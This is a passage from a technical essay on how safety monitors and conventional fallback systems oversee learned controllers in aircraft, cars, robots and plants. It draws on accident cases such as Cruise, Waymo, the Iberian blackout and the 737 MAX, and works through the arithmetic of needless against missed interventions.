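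That pilot does not have to notice every problem, because the aircraft's system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits, as The Air Current reports. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that after a trip things still seem to be going wrong at first, then slowly improve. A pilot who didn't expect this might try to intervene before the aircraft had recovered.

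The safety trips date from the late 1990s, and the Air Force kept them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for AI. This made it much easier to experiment because, as with Simplex, engineers didn't have to verify each version before flying it. The test teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, and sometimes flew a revised agent within hours. Gray rated every flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

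In September 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently, but they would have had very little time to notice a wrong turn and react.

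Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the other flights, and Kohler doesn't report how many times the automatic trips disconnected an agent. Without that count, we can't tell whether the agents reached a limit often or never.

### Blending commands instead of disconnecting the pilot

A safety trip takes control away completely, which interrupts the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tried a less abrupt method on the X-62A in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). They tested it on a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits, so the results are not direct evidence about AI pilots.

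Their system mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{pilot} + \lambda\,u_{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it started the backup manoeuvre now, and $\beta$ is a constant the designers choose. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, the pilot demands a pull of 3 g and the backup would pull 1 g, then the aircraft pulls 2.5 g. Unlike the car's safety filter, this method doesn't look for the permitted command closest to the pilot's, so it needs less computation but may change the command more than necessary.

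In one test, the researchers set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, they limited the load on the aircraft to between 0.2 and 4 g, this time by capping the command. The pilot pulled hard, and the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The researchers count all 14 of their tests as successes. But their simplified model of the aircraft had predicted no excess, so a designer would need to allow for such errors if the airframe could not safely exceed the limit.

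Test pilots still fly on board the X-62 VISTA and can disconnect its AI agents, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). In April 2026 the agents used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). A parallel programme tested stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

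### The F-16 system that overrules its pilot

Some F-16s in service have a conventional system that can overrule a human pilot. The Air Force began fitting this system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in autumn 2014. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, according to Singletary and colleagues, partly because hard turns can disorient pilots or make them lose consciousness.

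Hobbs and colleagues describe one such case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him three times over the radio to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

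The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path would come too close to the terrain on a stored digital map, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is going to clear the ground. It always uses the same manoeuvre, even where another might work better. This makes the system easier to verify, and pilots trust it more because they learned the same manoeuvre in training.

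The designers ranked the requirements for Auto GCAS in an unexpected order:

1. *Do no harm.* The recovery must not injure the pilot or leave the aircraft out of control. Auto GCAS must not act if equipment it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre.
2. *Do not interfere.* Auto GCAS must not act during landing. The pilot can switch it off, or choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying.
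3. *Prevent collisions.* Auto GCAS must recover the aircraft when the predicted path meets the terrain plus a safety margin.

Preventing collisions is the lowest priority, although it is the system's purpose. In terms of Fowler's equation, the designers ranked the risk that the system adds above the risk that it fails to remove. A sudden pull-up beside a tanker during refuelling, for example, could kill both crews.

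Ranking the avoidance of interference above the prevention of collisions is harder to defend on a single flight, because a crash is far worse than an interrupted mission. The argument depends on whether pilots leave the system on afterwards. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Suppose an early-acting version would prevent 98 of every 100 crashes, but pilots annoyed by false alarms switch it off for a fifth of their flying. It would then prevent only about 78. A later-acting version that prevented 90 would save more aircraft if pilots always left it on.

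The designers therefore made Auto GCAS act very late. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The researchers measured how much time the pilots had left when they pulled up, with zero meaning a recovery that just scraped the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, because a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up. The student's aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would fall about 1,350 feet in that time.

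This criterion suits a human pilot better than an AI one. An AI agent will not pass out, and false alarms will not lead it to turn off the system. But its developers may have no equivalent of the point at which an aware pilot would have acted, so they would need another way to decide when an intervention was unnecessary.

Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen even on weak evidence that someone is in the way, because people can usually take the stairs if the doors reopen needlessly. The two systems need different settings because their needless interventions have different consequences.

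The May 2016 recovery is good evidence that Auto GCAS can save a pilot, but one case can't establish how often it acts needlessly. Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98%, which increased test pilots' trust, but that figure alone doesn't separate missed collisions from needless recoveries. The requirements included recording data about every activation, so the Air Force should be able to count both.

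### NVIDIA's paired driving systems

NVIDIA has combined a learned and a conventional driving system in a production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA says that an *end-to-end* AI system does the main driving. This single learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate hand-written stages. A "classical safety stack" of more conventional driving software runs in parallel to add redundancy and keep the AI within limits.

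Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, introduced a learned driving model called Alpamayo in January 2026. According to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), he described it as trained from "camera-in to actuation-out". The version that NVIDIA released to researchers has ten billion parameters, far too many for anyone to formally verify. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Huang listed Alpamayo, the classical software and a "policy and safety evaluator" as parts of the company's full driving system. The evaluator's name suggests that it decides whether the AI or the classical software should drive.

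These descriptions don't establish how it decides, and the possible rules have quite different weaknesses:

- The evaluator could give control to the classical software when the AI reports low confidence. Safety would then depend partly on the AI's own estimate, which Adelard advises against.
- It could check each path that the AI plans against fixed rules, such as minimum distances to other cars. The rules might block good driving in unusual situations.
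- It could always choose the more cautious of the two plans. The car would then brake whenever either system made a false detection.

An outside engineer would also need to know whether the evaluator is a trained model and how it determines which system is right. With only two systems, a majority vote can't settle a conflict, as it can in the three-part design from Mobileye, another supplier.

The independence of the two systems matters just as much. NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, which could mean separate sensors for each system or separate software that processes data from the same cameras. Shared cameras would allow a common-cause failure, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from both systems. Even with separate sensors, the two systems might share blind spots if the classical software includes trained networks for recognising objects, as much conventional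 driving software does.

Axios describes the software in the CLA as driver assistance, so a human driver remains responsible for supervising it. NVIDIA says the car's active safety features contributed to its top award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. But the award is for the whole car, so NVIDIA would have to publish data on disagreements between the two driving systems to show how often they occur and which system is right.

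### How the arrangements compare

All of these systems leave some authority with a person, but switching one off can remove a protection. If an operator at Yokkaichi switches off the AI, the shutdown system still protects the plant, whereas an F-16 pilot who switches off Auto GCAS loses the protection it provides. Uber made a similar choice before a fatal crash in 2018, disabling a test car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

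The published results also measure different things. Google and Yokogawa mainly report savings. Where ENEOS and the Air Force mention interventions, they report that people did not have to take over, but they do not say how often an automatic limit acted.

| System | What the learned part may do | What can overrule it | Who can switch it off | Published results | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
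| Google's data-centre cooling | Choose cooling settings every five minutes | The local control system's constraints; operators | Operators, who return to conventional rules | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling (Google's claim) | Direct control in several data centres in August 2018 |
| Distillation column at Yokkaichi | Set two valves | Fixed limits, interlocks and emergency shutdown; operators | Operators, who return to manual valve control | 40% less steam than manual control (Yokogawa's claim) | More than four years of operation by 2026 |
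| Fadhili gas plant | Run the core of the acid-gas removal process | The existing plant's safety functions | Operators, presumably | 10% to 15% less steam and amine (early company results) | Under evaluation in October 2025 |
| X-62A | Fly the aircraft, including mock dogfights | Safety trips on more than 200 limits; the safety pilot | The safety pilot | No use of the pilots' switch in the 2023 dogfights | 27 intercepts in April 2026; radar upgrade next |
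| NVIDIA's system in the Mercedes CLA | Do the main driving | The classical software, by a rule that NVIDIA's descriptions leave unclear; the driver | The driver, presumably | Top Euro NCAP award for the whole car | Announced for the new CLA in January 2026 |
| F-16 Auto GCAS | None; a human pilot flies | Auto GCAS overrules the pilot with a roll and pull-up | The pilot can switch off Auto GCAS itself | A student pilot saved in May 2016; 98% reliability cited | In service since autumn 2014 |

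## When has the conservative choice caused harm?

Companies that run learned controllers rarely publish how often an automatic limit overruled one, so the best evidence of harm from caution comes from accident investigations. These have documented several cases in which equipment made things worse by entering its designated safe state or staying there. Two of the cases below involve robotaxis with learned components, while the power grid case and the two aircraft cases involve only conventional systems. None of them involves a conventional controller overruling a learned controller that was right. They are still relevant because an arbiter that always picks the conservative output will repeat any error in that output.

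### A robotaxi that pulled over after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise crossed an intersection in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped for about a twentieth of a second (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). It then began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

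According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was programmed to respond to a collision by either staying where it was or pulling over out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Staying put was the right response here, and the car would have done so if its software had registered a frontal impact rather than a side impact.

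The engineering firm Exponent traced the error in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg, so the tracking software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule would have let it stop, but its map also mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it moved off to find a better place.

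Another automatic rule ended the movement. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and one wheel spun. The mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The software never identified a person under the car, although a side camera had her legs in view throughout.

The car's learned components played a larger part in the events before it pulled over. A deep-learning model predicted where people and vehicles would go. It predicted that the pedestrian would clear the car's lane in time, so the car gained about 8 mph while she was still crossing in front of it. She did clear the lane, but the car then reached the scene of the Nissan's collision at a higher speed than it might have. The choice to pull over seems to have come from written rules, though the published analysis has many redactions.

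Koopman argues that the Cruise car could have stopped before hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead, but Exponent's summary concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable. At 18.4 mph, stopping in that distance takes steady braking of about 5.2 m/s² if the brakes respond immediately. If they respond after a quarter of a second, it takes 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit for a dry road. Whether the car could have stopped in time depends heavily on how quickly its brakes respond. There is no such dispute about whether it could have avoided dragging her, since it had already stopped.

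The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the standard behind the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky one available. He thinks the car should have waited for remote staff, who connected to it within five seconds, while it was still moving. He suggests that Cruise may have hurried to clear the road because earlier robotaxis had been heavily criticized for blocking traffic.

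California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company paused its driverless fleet two days later. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. Cruise estimated that the flaw could cause a collision that risked serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between about 5% and 39%, so road experience alone would probably not have exposed the flaw beforehand.

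### Robotaxis that waited for permission

Waymo's cars caused harm by staying where they were during a blackout in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, then waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the regulator that it designed the cars to wait so that they wouldn't enter an intersection inappropriately.

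On an ordinary day this works well because the answer usually comes quickly. From about 5 pm that evening, requests far exceeded their normal level and answers slowed down. Some cars sat at dark intersections, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Most of the cars still got through, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals that day.

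A modest surge in requests can overwhelm such a system. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 25, the queue grows by five cars every minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait at its intersection for seven and a half minutes, even though each answer takes no longer than before.

The power cut may also have made it harder to help the robotaxis. It knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and affected some of Waymo's own buildings. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis blocked others. Staff may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

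The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm about a car that was keeping a fire truck from an active fire.

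SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo says only 829 of its cars were in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA probably counted stops as cars, since Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Some of those stops were unrelated to dark signals. In over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to clear the remaining 63 or so by hand, which matches SFCTA's figure of 63.

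Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Smart Cities Dive reports that a fleet-wide update would also let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". A car that sends fewer requests will block fewer roads, but it may sometimes cross when a remote worker would have told it to wait. We would need to know how often workers tell cars to wait to judge that trade-off. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car, or how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

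Waymo's cars drive with learned components, but the harm came from a waiting rule the company had chosen. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, in Mexico Business News, quotes Koopman on the general problem: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

### Generators that disconnected to protect themselves

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Investigators found many causes, none of them a learned controller. One was a protection function in most large generators that disconnects them from the grid when the voltage is high enough that it might damage their equipment.

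Grid voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Generators can absorb reactive power, which holds the voltage down. Lightly loaded power lines produce it, which pushes the voltage up. So when a generator disconnects because the voltage is high, the grid may lose absorption that was keeping the voltage from rising further. Losing the generator's output can also leave some lines more lightly loaded, which pushes the voltage up too.

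ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, sets out the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

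The grid had lost about 2,000 MW of generation in 20 seconds, and the voltage rose as this happened. A second protection function then automatically cut off customers, the standard response when a grid has too little generation. This could not stop the collapse because the underlying problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

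In Spain, the 400 kV network could run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. They therefore had little margin, and a permitted voltage could trip a generator.

A precaution taken that morning had reduced the margin further. Grid operators had taken agreed steps to damp oscillations. The steps worked but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. The voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some of the large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of the coils' capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the coils by hand, and they had no time to connect the rest.

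The disconnections were only part of the cause. ENTSO-E (2026) also lists weak voltage control, differences in how operators regulate voltage, and rapid reductions in generators' output. Many generators' protection settings broke requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so some generators may have disconnected when they should have stayed on. In its 2025 interim findings, the panel could not yet explain most of the disconnections that began at 12:33:17 (Modern Power Systems, *Six months after the Iberian blackout*). Its final findings describe a cascade of disconnections due to high voltage.

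More than 50 million people lost power in the blackout of 28 April 2025, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Restoring supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was the first blackout in continental Europe's main grid to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting as the voltage rose, which may help explain why the existing defences didn't suit it. The panel made 17 recommendations, which include reviewing generators' protection settings and updating the automatic defence plans to handle fast voltage changes.

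### Cutting the power to a legged robot

A legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so when an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls. If a robot 1.7 m tall tips over stiffly, like a pole, its top hits the ground at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.7} \approx 7 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 25 km/h. Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ is the robot's height. A robot whose knees buckle comes down more gently, but it can still injure someone standing next to it, perhaps the person who pressed the button.

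Cutting power to a legged robot can make it fall and injure someone. This hazard is inferred from mechanics rather than from an accident investigation, so it doesn't show how often people get hurt. Many legged robots now walk under learned controllers, but one with a conventional controller would fall in the same way. The software for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, therefore has two kinds of stop. One cuts the power immediately, and the other makes the robot settle on the ground first. The second stop needs working motors and a working controller, either of which may be what has failed. In 2025 the standards body ISO was drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

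### Why a needless reactor shutdown is not free

Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction and is the right response to many faults. But a needless shutdown carries some risk, because it relies on equipment that might fail.

The hypothetical maintenance adviser described by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC could cause such shutdowns without being connected to the reactor's controls. If the maintenance cuts it recommends make the turbine trip more often, the reactor may have to shut down too, because the turbine normally takes its steam. After shutdown, the fuel still produces heat, initially about 6% or 7% of full power. For a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 MW, that is around 200 MW, and removing it depends on working pumps, valves and power supplies.

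Suppose this cooling fails dangerously after one shutdown in a million. A plant that shuts down once a year then has one such accident every million years on average. If poor maintenance raises the number of shutdowns to three a year, the average falls to one every 330,000 years or so, even though the safety systems are as good as ever. The interval is shorter still if poor maintenance has also degraded the cooling equipment.

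The regulators use this example to illustrate AI whose failure appears to have little or no direct effect on safety. They warn that existing engineering practices may not reveal such a secondary effect. The example is hypothetical, so it shows that the harm is possible but not that it is common.

A conventional control system can also create conditions that require a reactor's protection system to act. In *Item A-47*, the US regulator, the NRC, looked for failures of ordinary control systems that could cause problems such as overheating, overcooling or overfilling. It recommended that plants guard against both overfilling the steam generators and letting them boil dry. Adding water helps prevent them from boiling dry but makes overfilling worse, so a feedwater valve, like the isolation valve in the NRC's priority guidance, has no single safe position.

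### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down. People who had not fastened their seat belts hit the ceiling. It pitched down again less than three minutes later, but not as violently. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

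The flight control computers had acted to prevent a stall that was not about to happen. A wing stalls if its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. When the measured angle passes a limit, the A330's computers push the nose down, and in normal operation the pilots cannot override them. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

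The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report in 2011. The aircraft had three independent units supplying air data, and one of them had begun to send brief, wildly wrong values. The true angle of attack was about 2 degrees, but the faulty unit sometimes sent about 50. The computers had a method for rejecting such spikes:

1. They normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2.
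2. If either value differed too much from the middle value of the three, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted for about a second, they ignored the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
4. If it did not, they went back to using the current values when the 1.2 seconds were over.

The method failed when one short spike started the hold and another arrived just as the hold ended. The computers then accepted the second spike without comparing it with the other units' readings. The average of 50 and 2 degrees was 26 degrees, well above the limit, so the computers pushed the nose down.

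Two of the aircraft's three units were working and agreed with each other, so taking the middle value every time would have rejected the spike and prevented this. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with the faulty unit, then redesigned the method. The ATSB found no other case in which the flaw had caused a pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The software was entirely conventional and built to strict aviation standards, and the combination of inputs that made it fail was extremely rare.

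### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make its handling at high angles of attack meet certification rules. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pushing the nose down is the cautious response near a stall, but MCAS used the angle measured by only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

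On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor feeding MCAS read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS could act again. This cycle happened more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again acted on a false reading, and 157 people died.

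On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, which disabled MCAS, and flew on to Jakarta. A crew could therefore disable MCAS, but only if they recognised the problem in time. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. The motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

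Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the US aviation authority allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. MCAS involved no learning, and anyone with access to the design could have worked out what it would do if the sensor read 21 degrees too high, but Boeing's and the regulator's checks were inadequate.

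### Three causes of harm

These cases have three causes between them, and we can tell them apart by asking what would have prevented the harm.

A *safe state fixed without regard to circumstances* does harm when it is wrong for the situation, even if the system has perfect information. Cutting power to a standing legged robot makes it fall, however accurate its sensors are. With a *false input*, the action would have been right if the reading had been true. On Qantas flight 72, false readings led the flight computers to push the nose down. An aircraft near a stall needs that action, so a different safe state would not have helped. The last cause is *many units taking the same action at once*. One Waymo car waiting for an answer on its own is a minor nuisance, and a grid can usually run without one solar farm.

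| Case | Learned component involved? | Safe state wrong in context | False input | Many units at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes, in the driving; the pull-over seems to have followed written rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waymo, 2025 | Yes, in the driving; waiting was a design choice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | No | Yes | No, though many settings were wrong | Yes |
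| Legged robot losing power | Sometimes, but it makes no difference | Yes | No | No |
| Qantas flight 72, 2008 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | No | No | Yes | No |

The Cruise case appears under two causes because either of two changes would have helped. With correct tracking, the software would have chosen the emergency stop. A rule against moving after any collision until a person had checked would have kept the car still despite the tracking error.

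Harm from many units at once is the hardest to find by testing, because each unit may pass every test on its own. Suppose that every generator in a region disconnects at a voltage $V_{trip}$, and that each disconnection raises the voltage for the rest by $\Delta V$. If the voltage starts at $V_0$, a cascade begins after $n$ unrelated losses once

$$V_0 + n\,\Delta V \ge V_{trip}$$

Suppose generators disconnect when the voltage reaches 440 kV, and each loss of a generator raises it by 1 kV. Starting from 420 kV, the region can lose 19 generators without a cascade. Starting from 435 kV, it can lose only four, and losing a fifth disconnects all the rest. No generator has malfunctioned, and testing one alone would not reveal the problem. A fleet of vehicles running the same version of a learned controller and the same arbiter has a similar problem, because whatever makes one vehicle stop may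 well make the others stop too.

### What case reports cannot show

Accident reports can show that the conservative choice sometimes causes harm, but not how often it does more harm than good. Suppose a protection function acts 1,000 times. It prevents 30 accidents, causes one, and makes no difference the other 969 times. Investigators will probably write a long report on the accident it caused, but nobody will write one on the 30 it prevented. Someone who read only accident reports would conclude that the function should be removed.

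A few of the cases come with a failure rate, which helps a little. The ATSB counted one failure in 28 million flight hours, and Cruise estimated how many miles its cars would drive before the flaw recurred. But neither figure includes the benefits. We don't know how many stalls the A330's protection has prevented, or how many further collisions robotaxis have avoided by pulling out of traffic after a crash.

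We also can't tell from the reports what a different arbiter would have done, because investigators had no learned controller to compare with MCAS or with the generators' protection. A learned controller with access to both of the 737's sensors might have detected the false reading, or it might have failed in an unexpected way. Such failures also usually have several causes. The Iberian panel found no single root cause, so nobody can say how much of the blackout to blame on the generators that disconnected.

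Some of the evidence comes from parties with an interest in the outcome. Cruise paid for the investigations into its crash, and Koopman advises readers to assume the investigations present the company as favourably as possible. The counts of Waymo's stops come from Waymo itself.

A complete log of interventions would be better evidence than any number of accident reports, provided someone independent judged what would have happened without each one. That judgement is fairly easy for an F-16 that was diving at the ground, but much harder for a car that stopped at a dark intersection and might have crossed safely.

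## When does a needless intervention cost too much?

A designer can't determine from accident reports alone how cautious to make an arbiter. Simple arithmetic can help if the designer can estimate how likely an accident is and how bad each kind of error would be.

### The break-even probability

Let $C$ be the cost of a needless intervention and $L$ the cost of a missed one. Both can include injuries and damage as well as money. If the probability that an accident is coming is $p$, intervening wastes $(1-p)C$ on average, and carrying on loses $pL$. Intervening is therefore cheaper on average if

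$$pL > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a missed intervention does 1,000 units of harm. If a needless one does 1 unit, the arbiter should intervene whenever the probability that something is wrong exceeds about 0.1%. If a needless one does 50 units, that threshold rises to about 4.8%.

The formula favours the conservative output in most plants only because $L$ is usually far larger than $C$. If the two were equal, the arbiter should intervene only when an accident was more likely than not. Pushing an aircraft's nose down soon after take-off, as MCAS did, can be as deadly as the stall it is meant to prevent, so it requires much better evidence than one sensor provides.

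An arbiter could apply this rule directly only if it had a trustworthy value for $p$, which the confidence values of learned controllers don't provide. The rule is more useful to engineers choosing how sensitive to make a monitor. They should apply it to the extra interventions that a more sensitive setting would cause, because the average over all interventions can mislead. Suppose that for every 100 real dangers, one setting catches 97 and causes 4,000 needless interventions, while a more sensitive one catches 99 and causes 10,000. About 1% of the sensitive setting's interventions are justified, well above the 0.1% threshold. But it catches only two more dangers and causes 6,000 more needless interventions, so about 0.03% of the extra interventions are justified. With $L = 1,000$ and $C = 1$, the extra interventions prevent 2,000 units of loss and add 6,000.

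### Why most interventions are needless when danger is rare

Suppose one hour in 100,000 is dangerous, which is about one hour in eleven years of continuous operation. A monitor catches 99% of the dangers and wrongly intervenes in one safe hour in 1,000. It is right in 99.9% of safe hours, yet there are about 100 needless interventions for every real danger. If $\pi$ is the fraction of hours that are dangerous, $m$ the monitor's miss rate and $f$ its rate of needless interventions in safe hours, then

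$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{intervention}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

This comes to about 1%. With $L = 1,000$, the average cost over 100,000 hours is:

| Cost of a needless intervention | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 510 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5,010 |

The monitor stops being worthwhile when $C$ reaches about 10. Catching 99.9% of dangers instead of 99% would barely change that threshold, but cutting needless interventions to one in 10,000 safe hours would raise it to about 100. When danger is rare and stopping is expensive, engineers therefore gain more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few dangers.

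To interpret an error rate, we also need to know how often the monitor makes a decision. The arbiter in the car example decides ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If it wrongly intervened in one decision in a million, and the errors were independent, the car would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving.

### Either channel, both channels or two of three

A designer can also change the balance between the two errors by combining channels. Suppose each channel misses a danger with probability $m$ and requests a needless shutdown with probability $f$, and that the channels fail independently. If both probabilities are small, the approximate results are:

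| Rule | Missed | Needless | Missed if $m$ = 1% | Needless if $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | $m$ | $f$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two can shut down | $m^2$ | $2f$ | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Both of two must agree | $2m$ | $f^2$ | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three must agree | $3m^2$ | $3f^2$ | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With two channels, any change that makes needless shutdowns less likely makes missed hazards more likely, and vice versa, but a third channel lets the designer reduce both. The general rule, given in Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, is that if any $k$ of $n$ channels can shut the process down, a needless shutdown takes $k$ false signals and a missed hazard takes $n-k+1$ failures. Two-of-four voting therefore misses a hazard only if three channels fail at once, but two false signals are still enough to stop the process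 needlessly.

These figures are much too good if the channels share weaknesses. Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's misses have a cause that disables the other channel too. The miss rate when either channel can shut down becomes

$$\beta m + [(1-\beta)m]^2$$

With $m$ = 0.01 and $\beta$ = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, eleven times the earlier figure. If the shared causes disable all three channels in the two-of-three system, its miss rate rises to about 0.0012. The either-channel rule then catches dangers only slightly more often than the two-of-three system, but it still causes far more needless shutdowns.

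Shared causes can also produce needless shutdowns. For two-of-three voting, Lundteigen and Rausand give the rate as approximately

$$6\,[(1-\beta_S)\lambda]^2\,T + \beta_S\lambda$$

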